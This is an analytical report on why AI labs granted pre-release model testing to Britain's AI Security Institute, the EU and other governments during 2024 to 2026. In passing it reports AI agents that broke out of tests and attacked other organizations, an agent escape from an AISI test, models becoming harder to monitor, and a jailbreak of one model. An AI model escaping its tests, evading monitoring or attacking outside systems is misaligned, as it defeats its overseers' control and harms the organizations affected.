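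OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, about three months after the White House reportedly completed its framework for classified testing. If labs had turned to the British government mainly because US classified testing wasn't ready, they should have become less interested once it was. The continued access is only weak evidence against the classified-knowledge explanation, because the framework covers hacking and OpenAI may still have wanted British knowledge about biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI may also have doubted that the American program would work.

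The idea that British secrets have made an American lab's model safer is an inference. AISI's staff from the intelligence agencies presumably use what they know when they design tests, but neither AISI nor the labs have publicly described a British secret that led to a change in a model or its safeguards. Outsiders couldn't identify such a change, because a lab could present it as a routine improvement.

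Secrecy doesn't fully explain the lack of examples. Anthropic told the public that NNSA's knowledge had helped it build a filter without revealing what NNSA knew. A lab that had received similar help from Britain would have had a reason to say so, since it would have made both sides look good. But British agencies may have refused permission, or the help may have been too minor to mention. The lack of examples is therefore mild evidence that classified knowledge wasn't the main reason labs gave AISI access. The evidence is stronger for nuclear weapons, where Anthropic had a better source in the US.

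## Which governments got access, and what that shows about regulation and markets

Britain's AISI was testing unreleased models by 2024, while the EU was still asking for access to one in the summer of 2026. If labs let governments test their models in order to win over regulators, the EU should have got access first. Its economy is about five times the size of Britain's, and its AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, while Britain has no law on frontier models.

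The table compares seven governments. Market size is each economy's approximate annual output in 2024.

| Government | Documented pre-release access | Binding AI law | Market size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Several models since 2024, including OpenAI's o1 (2024), Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 (2025), and GPT-6.2 Astra (2026); also Mythos Preview (April 2026) | None for frontier models | $3.6 trillion |
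| EU | None clearly before release; GPT-5.5 Cyber (May 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 (September 2026) | AI Act, with powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | $19 trillion |
| Japan | None documented for Mythos Preview | A 2025 law that promotes AI and has no penalties | $4 trillion |
| South Korea | None documented for Mythos Preview | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | $1.9 trillion |
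| Singapore | None documented for Mythos Preview | No general AI law | $0.5 trillion |
| Canada | None documented for Mythos Preview | None; a proposed law lapsed in January 2025 | $2.2 trillion |
| Australia | None documented for Mythos Preview | No general AI law | $1.8 trillion |

The last five rows are based on a single New York Times report that AISI was the only foreign government body that had Mythos Preview for safety testing. That applies only to this model, so Japan or Singapore may have tested a different one before release.

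Economic output is also a crude measure of a country's value to an AI company. Britain is one of OpenAI's biggest markets, so the company may value British goodwill more than the table suggests. But it is hard to believe that any lab values it above the goodwill of 27 countries that can fine it.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 partner organizations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, when it announced the model in April 2026, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*. AISI also had access. In conversations with Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, Anthropic explained how the model worked but didn't let the agency test it, The Decoder reported.

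Among EU bodies, the AI Office had the most obvious claim to access, because it is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament on 6 May that her office had held talks with Anthropic but still didn't have Mythos, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic had declined to attend the hearing, citing short notice. That month, 30 members of the Parliament wrote to the Commission asking it to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

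OpenAI saw an opportunity, and George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led its talks with Brussels, wrote to the Commission offering access to a new model that could find weaknesses in software. He said the aim was to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and infrastructure. By the end of May, the EU had access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*.

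OpenAI appears to have been courting a government while its rival was out of favor. It was also contacting individual EU countries about the model, and a country that defends its power grid with an OpenAI model may become a customer. The goodwill explanation is therefore partly right, but OpenAI may have wanted goodwill from governments as buyers as much as regulators.

Quartz relayed reports that Anthropic attributed the delay to needing US government clearance before giving the model to a foreign government. It also relayed reports that the US government had blocked, on national security grounds, some of Anthropic's earlier attempts to share Mythos more widely. If those reports are right, the list of governments with Mythos reflects American policy as well as Anthropic's preferences.

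Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to ask for access in person. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told them that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, the company's program that lets selected organizations use Mythos to find and fix security flaws, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that within days Anthropic also extended Mythos to 150 more companies in 15 countries, subject to security requirements.

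The terms of the offer to ENISA had not been settled. A source quoted by Agence Europe said the priority was a framework for secure access, and Diena.lt reported that the two sides also had to agree on what access Anthropic would get to EU systems through Mythos. The EU had reason to be careful, because an agency that uses a company's model to look for vulnerabilities in its own networks may reveal them to that company. This caution may have caused some of the delay.

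On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5, the next version of Mythos, and to Fable 5, a related model that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The US government later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions remained unsure whether they could get access to Mythos.

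The dispute ended on 10 September, when the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. That was more than three months after Anthropic's offer and five months after the company first announced Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) called this access a partial achievement, because ENISA wouldn't get the newer Mythos 5.1. AISI didn't get that version either.

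ENISA's access also came late. Selected partners had been using Mythos 5 for three months before ENISA got it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA received GPT-6 Astra much sooner, about a week after its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. In both cases, outside users had the model before the EU could have warned the lab.

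US policy doesn't fully explain why the UK got access to Mythos 5 before the EU, since both are foreign. AISI was running the model in its cyber tests in late July, six weeks after Lutnick's order, while ENISA waited until September. Either the US government was more willing to let the British have the model, or AISI could start sooner because it had already agreed its terms with Anthropic.

### Whether the Commission's new powers changed anything

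On 2 August 2026, during these negotiations, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and require corrections under Article 93 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). It can also impose fines.

In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it received Mythos "if needed". Five weeks after they began, ENISA had the model. The timing suggests that the law worked, but does not prove it.

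The timing of Anthropic's offer counts against the idea that fear of enforcement drove it. Anthropic made the offer in late May, two months before the Commission could enforce anything, and OpenAI had offered its own model earlier that month. Anthropic could have been responding to a power it knew was coming, but then it is odd that it kept Mythos 5.1 from ENISA once that power was in force. The Commission hasn't said whether pressure produced the deal.

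The powers have changed what labs must explain in writing. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered model security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that makers of the riskiest models got extra questions.

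The Commission wrote again to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about incidents where their AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organizations. It followed up in November, asking how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Both companies replied. The labs would not have to answer the same questions from a British minister.

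Answering the Commission's questions gives it much less access than letting it test a model. In December, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" about the incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Campaigners were urging it to evaluate the models, and Hungary had proposed placing EU safety teams inside the labs, which would make little sense if the Commission already saw everything it wanted.

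Another reason the Act may do little for testing before release is that it generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains. Experts therefore doubted that it covered the escaped agents. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, Europe's powers are weakest over unreleased models, and a lab that shares one with Brussels is still mostly doing so by choice.

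Labs may also expect the US government to protect them. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that thinks the Commission will hesitate to punish it has less reason to seek the Commission's goodwill.

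Access has not brought the labs much leniency either. By early December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models ENISA was testing, though it might delay them until January.

### The regulator and the agency next door

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos under a voluntary deal, and the Commission didn't announce any use of its power to evaluate models. The AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and there is no public report that the office received Mythos. The Next Web nevertheless treated ENISA's access as an early example of the Act working as intended.

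RUSI, a British defense and security institute, writes that labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A tester's list of faults is free advice to a lab, but it may also become evidence against the lab if the tester can issue fines.

This nearly reverses the goodwill explanation, since it means that regulatory power can discourage access. That idea fits ENISA, as well as AISI and its American counterpart, neither of which can punish a lab. Within the EU, ENISA and the AI Office serve the same market under the same law, so neither market size nor the strictness of the law can explain why Anthropic dealt with them differently.

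There are other possible explanations, however. Anthropic offered Mythos through a program for defending computer systems, which is ENISA's job and not the AI Office's. The AI Office also began enforcement with only 36 people, according to The Next Web, and some of its officials thought it was understaffed. A lab that wanted to keep its secrets from the regulator would also be taking a risk by giving ENISA access, because what one EU body learns may well reach another.

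OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did seek the AI Office's goodwill in an easier way, by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which gives companies a recognized means of showing that they comply with the Act. Signing earned Anthropic some patience from the AI Office, even though the company had not given the office access to Mythos. When Sioli spoke to the European Parliament about the model, she said she hoped Anthropic would take the precautions it had promised by signing.

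### Britain's missing law

Britain allows a different comparison because the tester has stayed the same while the threat of a law has changed. More than two years after winning the 2024 election, Labour still hadn't passed the binding regulation it had promised for frontier labs.

| Period | Prospect of a British law | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Conservative ministers talk of "future binding requirements" | Only Google DeepMind has reportedly shared an unreleased model |
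| Late 2024 | Labour takes office with its promise of regulation | Anthropic and OpenAI share unreleased models |
| 2025 | No law passes | Labs add helpful-only models and private details of their safeguards |
| January to August 2026 | A minister says legislation could eventually form part of the approach | AISI tests Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra |
| September to December 2026 | Still no law | Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1; AISI later tests Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra |

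Access increased in the second half of 2024, when the threat of law rose, and kept getting deeper in 2025, even though no law appeared. The number of models AISI tested was about the same in its second year as in its first. It evaluated 16 in the first year and had reached 30 in total by the end of 2025. These counts include models that were already public.

The only clear setback came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI. Nothing happened to the British bill that month. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that when AI Minister Kanishka Narayan announced in October that testing would continue, he credited close work with the United States. He was "very confident" of testing the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the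 permanence of any outcome". He did not mention the threat of a British law, as he might have if he believed it kept the models coming.

The companies' public statements don't show what they thought of Labour's promise. Meta's objection to foreign rules and the other complaints of early 2024 came before Labour took office. Amodei later supported putting independent testing into law, which one wouldn't expect from somebody using voluntary tests to prevent a law. But a company can want a law at home and still fear another one abroad, and a lab that opposed the British bill would probably have told ministers so in private.

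### Heading off a law, rewarding restraint or respecting skill

The labs may have given Britain access to forestall legislation. Ministers who can tell Parliament that AISI already tests new models can more easily argue that a law is unnecessary, which would give the labs good reason to keep providing access. This would explain why access continued in 2025, when Britain could still pass a law, and why the EU, which had already passed one, got less.

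This reading is hard to disprove because it can explain almost any pattern of access. The labs could be trying to stop a law if access rises when one is threatened, or to keep the threat from returning if access stays high after it fades. The reading also implies that the labs took a strange risk, because every safeguard that AISI breaks is an argument for regulation, and a lab that wanted politicians to stop worrying about AI could have found a better way than letting the government look for dangers.

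The EU comparison gives this reading less support than it seems to, because labs still have plenty to bargain over after a law passes. The AI Office decides whom to investigate and how strictly to enforce the rules, and it told Soares that it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies. A lab that risks a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales has at least as much reason to please that office as to please a British minister who might introduce a bill.

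Light regulation does not seem to be enough to earn a government access. Singapore, Canada and Australia regulate AI lightly, and Japan's AI law is mild, but as far as anyone has reported, none of the four had Mythos Preview in April 2026. A CEPA article does list Britain's position outside the AI Act among the country's advantages, but it was written by a policy fellow sponsored by Google, which would naturally prefer light rules.

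This objection is weaker against RUSI's narrower version, that labs avoid testers who can punish them. RUSI claims only that a lack of legal power makes a tester acceptable to labs, not that it is enough to get a model. Australia's institute, for example, may pose no threat to a lab but have nothing to offer it.

The remaining explanation is competence. AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to Bloomberg reporting that Stan cites. Herbie Bradley, who helped set AISI up, attributed its success to early political will, freedom to operate, money and talented staff. Canada and Australia belong to the same Five Eyes intelligence alliance as Britain but didn't get Mythos Preview, which suggests that being a trusted ally wasn't enough. Australia opened its own AI security center only in 2026, after its leaders met AISI's chief technology officer to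 discuss the idea.

Competence is also a poor explanation of why the labs started giving AISI access, because they promised Britain access before AISI existed. It is a good explanation of why they kept coming back, but AISI became skilled partly by testing the models they gave it. Another government that had secured the same promise in 2023, and spent as much, might now be the obvious place to take a new model.

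Testing skill also can't explain why Osborne offered OpenAI's model to the Commission. The size of the European market, a rival's bad press and the AI Act powers that would soon take effect all fit the offer better.

These patterns are weak evidence, because the comparison covers only seven governments and one of them, Britain, does nearly all the testing. Britain moved first, spent more, is home to Google DeepMind's headquarters, has close ties to American intelligence, and has no frontier AI law, so the comparison can't show which of these differences, if any, explain its access. Comparing only the other six wouldn't help, because none of them is a clear case of pre-release access.

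Still, the simplest form of the goodwill explanation fails even on this evidence, because the labs didn't take their unreleased models first to the government with the biggest market and the strictest law. Goodwill probably helped Europe get access after release, and it may have helped start the arrangement with Britain.

The AI Office could soon provide a better test. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model evaluations, according to Mätzler, and it has asked labs about their outside testing. If it builds a team as good as AISI's and the labs still won't show it a model before release, the most likely reason will be its power to fine them.

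## Which companies cooperated less, and why

Companies are easier to compare than governments in one respect, because they all deal with the same AISI under the same British law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all let AISI test models before release. There is no public record of AISI testing a model from Meta, Microsoft, xAI or Amazon before release.

In the table, "not documented" means only that no public source names a test or an agreement. The company may have refused, AISI may never have asked, or the two may have worked together privately.

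| Company | First AISI test before release | Latest AISI test before release | Known refusals and missed tests | Agreement with the UK | Agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 (late 2024) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | No model named | Memorandum, July 2025 | August 2024, since renegotiated |
| Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (late 2024) | Probably Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Missed: Claude 3 (March 2024). Refused: Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Memorandum, February 2025 | August 2024, since renegotiated |
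| Google DeepMind | Gemini Ultra (by February 2024) | Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026), before general release | Missed: Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), shared after release | Memorandum and research agreement, December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Meta | Not documented | Not documented | No model named, but reportedly no access given by April 2024 | Not documented | Not documented |
| Microsoft | Not documented | Not documented | No model named | Agreement with AISI, May 2026 | May 2026 |
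| xAI | Not documented | Not documented | No model named | Not documented | May 2026 |
| Amazon | Not documented | Not documented | No model named | None documented for testing; funds AISI research | Not documented |

The only clear refusal came from one of the most cooperative companies, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 while Washington was objecting to British testing.

Gaps in the public record are weaker evidence of low cooperation than they seem. In the AI Security Institute's list of its posts up to late October 2026, the headlines and summaries mention models from OpenAI and Anthropic but none from Meta, Microsoft, xAI or Amazon. They don't mention a Gemini model either, though Google DeepMind has shared several, so a company can evidently cooperate for years without appearing there.

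### Meta's objection

In April 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that AI companies can't be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He added that Meta's "principal relationship" was with the American institute.

Clegg had a point about the burden of dealing with many governments. If ten or more each want accounts, meetings and a few weeks with a model, a company could spend more time dealing with testers than preparing the launch. But the British and American institutes had agreed that same month to test models jointly, so Meta could have satisfied both with one round of testing.

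Later evidence weakens Clegg's point about the American institute. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* lists the five companies with CAISI testing agreements in May 2026, and Meta isn't one of them. Meta may have shared models without a published agreement, or signed one later. When he spoke, the American institute was five months old and hadn't announced a testing agreement with any lab, so the "relationship" may have consisted mostly of conversations.

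The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed in Seoul a month after Clegg's interview, lend some support to his position. Under those commitments, according to Fortune (2025), a company should share with its home government any details too sensitive to publish, which for Meta means the US government.

There is little evidence that Meta has shared anything with AISI since then. Eastern Eye reported in 2026 that AISI tests Meta's systems before wider deployment, but it named no model and gave no date. Meta didn't tell the public much either. Its 2025 report on Llama 4 was about as short as a Google report that drew heavy criticism that year, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

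Meta doesn't seem to have suffered for holding out. Peter Kyle said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, the UK government had reportedly delayed its AI law to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach, according to TIME. This complicates the theory that labs cooperate to prevent a law, because a law would cover every large developer. A company that wants to prevent one can leave the cooperating to its rivals and still benefit.

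### Does open release make a test less useful?

Meta may have had another reason to care less about AISI's tests, though Clegg didn't mention it. The company published the weights of its Llama models, so anybody could download and alter them.

AISI has helped labs most by finding holes in their safeguards, and many of those safeguards run on the lab's own servers. OpenAI can put a filter in front of GPT-5, watch for suspicious requests and ban the person making them. Meta can't do that when somebody runs Llama on their own computer. It can train the model to refuse, but a user can retrain it to comply and then doesn't need a jailbreak. A list of jailbreaks is therefore less useful to a company that publishes weights.

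Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that this works on open protein models, but that further training may undo it. A test before release could show a developer how well the method had worked, so safeguard tests still have some value for open models.

Tests of what a model can do ought to matter more when the weights will be public. If a lab discovers after launch that its closed model can help make a weapon, it can switch the model off, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. When a test of an open model finds a serious danger, often the only remedy is not to publish, so a company that has already decided to publish may be less willing to have the model tested.

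The company also knows that AISI can test the model later without its help. AISI has done this with open models from China. In 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer can read such results for free without delaying its launch.

A lab that is about to publish its weights has little to fear from a leak, so open release removes one reason to refuse access. Open release also can't explain why AISI has no documented test of a closed model from xAI or Amazon. Meta has never publicly given open release as its reason for keeping models from AISI.

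### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind cooperated first. When the UK government launched AISI in November 2023, it named the company as a partner, alongside the United States and Singapore. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that AISI had access to the unreleased Gemini Ultra, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. The Financial Times report supports TIME's later account of the test.

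On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing any safety results. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. But days earlier Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. A short model card (Google's name for a system card) followed on 16 April. On 28 April, Google added 17 pages of detail, which mentioned outside testers without naming them. When Fortune asked in April whether the British or American institute had tested the model, Google didn't answer.

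On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter released through PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with dates.

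Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it, although most readers would take its reply to mean that AISI had tested the model before launch.

The parliamentarians were right to criticize Google's secrecy. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* quotes the Seoul commitment to explain "how, if at all" governments help to assess a model's risks, and Google did so only after five months and questions from a reporter. It is harder to show that Google broke a promise by giving AISI the model late, because companies had agreed in Seoul only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and Google had promised Sunak "early or priority access" in 2023.

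Google hasn't explained why AISI got the model late. The most likely reason is haste, since Google said at the time that it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap". OpenAI was also in a hurry when it launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025, 22 days before publishing the safety report.

The case also weakens the idea that a London office makes a company cooperate. Google DeepMind was based in London both when it shared Gemini Ultra early and when it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro late. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco, have the longest lists of documented tests. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have had large London offices for years.

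But a company in London is easier to embarrass. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies too but had focused on Google because it was nearby. PauseAI also planned a protest of more than 100 people for that June. This pressure may have encouraged Google DeepMind to cooperate afterward, though it hadn't been enough to make the company do so in March.

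In December 2025, less than four months after the letter, Google DeepMind signed its memorandum with the British government and also agreed to joint research with AISI on monitoring how AI systems reason and on AI's economic effects. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025), who work for Google DeepMind, wrote that the company had partnered with AISI since November 2023 to test its "most capable models", but they didn't say which tests came before release.

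Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI could stay objective about a research partner. William Isaac didn't answer directly, but he said the research was separate from the two organizations' other dealings, involved no payment and concerned future questions more than current models. The lack of payment addresses the financial concern, but AISI could now lose joint papers as well as access if it offends the company.

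Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Narayan said on 12 October that AISI was testing the model, but nobody has said when AISI's access began, so the cybersecurity experts may have had it before AISI did. Google also published much more this time. The safety report is 217 pages long, according to Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

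Google may have behaved differently because the model was different, not because of the parliamentarians. The company thought Argon's hacking skills made it too dangerous to release to everybody at once, and a staged release leaves time for testing.

### Microsoft, xAI and Amazon

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. Developers often give CAISI models with weakened safeguards or none, according to NIST. CAISI has also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

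Microsoft announced its agreement with AISI on the same day. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Google and xAI had also agreed to testing by both institutes. But NIST mentioned only CAISI in its announcement, and AISI and Microsoft mentioned no other company in theirs, so ITPro probably combined the two announcements by mistake. There is therefore no good evidence that xAI had an agreement with AISI.

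Microsoft took a long time to reach an agreement with AISI. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed it among the companies that had promised pre-release access before the Bletchley summit, and in February 2024 it was one of four companies pressing AISI to say how long tests would take. Microsoft has given no reason for the delay. It may not have needed its own agreement until it had its own frontier models, because for years its most important AI products ran on OpenAI's models, which AISI was already testing.

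Microsoft also seems untroubled by Clegg's concern about dealing with many governments. In the same announcement, it said it would work with other countries' AI institutes through their international network. Microsoft operates in about as many countries as Meta does, so the number of governments can't by itself explain Meta's absence.

xAI attended the Bletchley summit but has no documented dealings with AISI since. In August 2025, TIME reported that it still hadn't published a safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. xAI has given no public reason for the lack of British tests.

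Amazon hasn't given AISI access to unreleased models either, though its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, attended Bletchley and helps pay for AISI's Alignment Project. AISI may not have asked for access, since it assessed only 30 models in its first two years and Amazon's have rarely been among the most capable. That explanation is less plausible for xAI and Meta, which have competed more directly with the leading labs.

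### Explanations that fit only some companies

The idea that companies preferred to work with their home government fits xAI best, since it signed an agreement with the US government and has no known agreement with the UK government. It doesn't fit Meta or Amazon, which have no documented agreement with either. Nor does it fit Google DeepMind, which shared a model with the UK's AISI more than two years before the US's CAISI announced an agreement with the company.

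Some companies may also have cooperated less because they had too few safety researchers to give AISI as much staff time as OpenAI did in 2025. xAI's missing report is consistent with this, though it doesn't show how many people xAI employs on safety. The explanation fails for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which can afford to hire the researchers they need. Even at xAI, a small team would be partly a choice. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, made a similar point about Google when he asked how much of its AI investment was going into public safety.

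As far as outsiders can tell, the labs that did the least testing themselves also cooperated less with AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic have large testing programs of their own and are AISI's most regular partners. If labs cooperated mainly for AISI's expertise, those with few testers should have been the keenest, because they had the most to gain from free ones. Perhaps a company has to be fairly good at safety before it can use AISI's advice.

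Deadlines explain single missed tests better than they explain a company's whole record. A rushed launch could explain the missed test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and perhaps that of Claude 3. But OpenAI and Anthropic launch models at least as often as anybody else. AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in less than a week, and a company that has released models for three years has surely had time for a test that short.

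The beliefs of the companies' leaders only partly match the table. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 warning about AI, and their companies are the three with documented tests. But Elon Musk had also long expressed concern about advanced AI, as TIME noted in January 2025, and his company, xAI, is among those without a documented AISI test. His concern may have pushed him toward building his own AI instead of letting the British government examine it. Anthropic also released Claude 3 untested, and Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro late, even though Amodei and Hassabis had signed the warning.

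Sunak also asked Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in person for access, presumably because their companies were building the most capable models. The companies with worried leaders were therefore also the ones that had promised Sunak access in person and whose models AISI most wanted to see. Microsoft reportedly made a similar promise, but no test of its models is documented, which suggests that a promise alone wasn't enough.

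AISI knows which companies it has asked for a model and how each one answered. If Meta and xAI repeatedly refused, their leaders' priorities probably matter a lot. If AISI seldom asked them, their blank entries reflect how AISI spends its time more than those priorities.

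## What happened when Washington asked labs to hold models back in 2026

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US officials had tested them. By mid-October, it had reportedly dropped the request. For a few weeks, a lab that cooperated with Britain risked annoying its own government, while the benefits of cooperating stayed much the same. The episode is therefore a before-and-after test of how much the labs valued cooperation, though a rough one because nobody has said publicly when the White House first made the request.

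| Date in 2026 | Event | Who has vouched for it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to selected US organizations, and AISI doesn't get it | Anthropic on the release, AISI's director on the lack of access |
| By 3 September | AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before its release | The UK's Cabinet Office |
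| Reported 24 September | The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to let US officials test new models first | Unnamed American and British officials |
| Reported 11 October | The White House drops the request | A newspaper report, partly confirmed by AI Minister Kanishka Narayan the next day |
| By 12 October | AISI is testing Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan |
| By mid-November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra before its release | OpenAI |

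Press reports often confuse Anthropic's three Mythos models. Mythos Preview came first, in April, and Anthropic gave AISI early access to it, according to City AM's *AI security officials warn on Anthropic model as Bank to hold meeting*. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* explains that Anthropic launched Mythos 5, a more powerful version, on 9 June. AISI was running Mythos 5 in cyber tests by late July, but it didn't get Mythos 5.1.

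ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* dates Mythos 5 to April, but the April model was Mythos Preview. It also describes September as the first time Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing, but Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024 without a British test.

### What Anthropic learned in June

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued his order in June, the government said there was a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could already do what it unlocked. SC Media reported that more than 100 security specialists signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the order.

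The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company kept its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. According to ITPro, Anthropic got the controls lifted by tightening its safeguards and offering the US government expanded early access. It thus used early access, which it gives AISI voluntarily, to settle a dispute with its own government.

Anthropic was also in a weaker position than its rivals. The Trump administration had tried to label it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its technology be used for fully autonomous weapons, though a judge blocked the resulting ban. RUSI argued in June that a company with that history has little leverage to refuse the US government voluntary access. By early September, Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion and expected to sell shares to the public within weeks, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language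 summary of the Financial Times' reporting, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Another ban then could have wrecked the sale.

### What officials have confirmed

Politico published its report on 24 September. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

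These sources were all anonymous, but they came from two governments with different interests, so the White House very probably did make the request. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Nobody has published the request, so outsiders don't know how long US officials wanted for their review or whether they threatened any penalty.

The American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the labs shared the models with partners. That makes some sense for a model that can find unknown holes in government software, because early access gives a government time to fix them. It's a weaker reason to keep the model from AISI, a small team in an allied government whose purpose in using the model is to measure it. Washington might have worried about AISI's security after agents escaped one of its tests in July, but no official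 has given that as a reason.

The evidence about Mythos 5.1 is firmer. Anthropic said when it announced the model that it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that de Zoete told Byrne that no organization outside the United States had the model and that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic was the source for this account of who had Mythos 5.1.

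De Zoete's letter confirms that AISI did not have access to the model, but it doesn't establish why. He was repeating what Anthropic had told AISI, and he had good reason to be polite to the company because he wanted access to its next model.

### Was this policy for "every new frontier model"?

The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to go first because the labs were American, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy should have covered GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, which came out two days after Mythos 5.1. But according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Cabinet Office said AISI had tested Astra before its public release.

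The official may still have been right. The White House wanted US officials to test first, which doesn't rule out a British test before launch. If American agencies finished testing Astra in August and AISI started afterward, OpenAI would have followed the policy and still given Britain early access. Neither government has published the test dates needed to confirm this.

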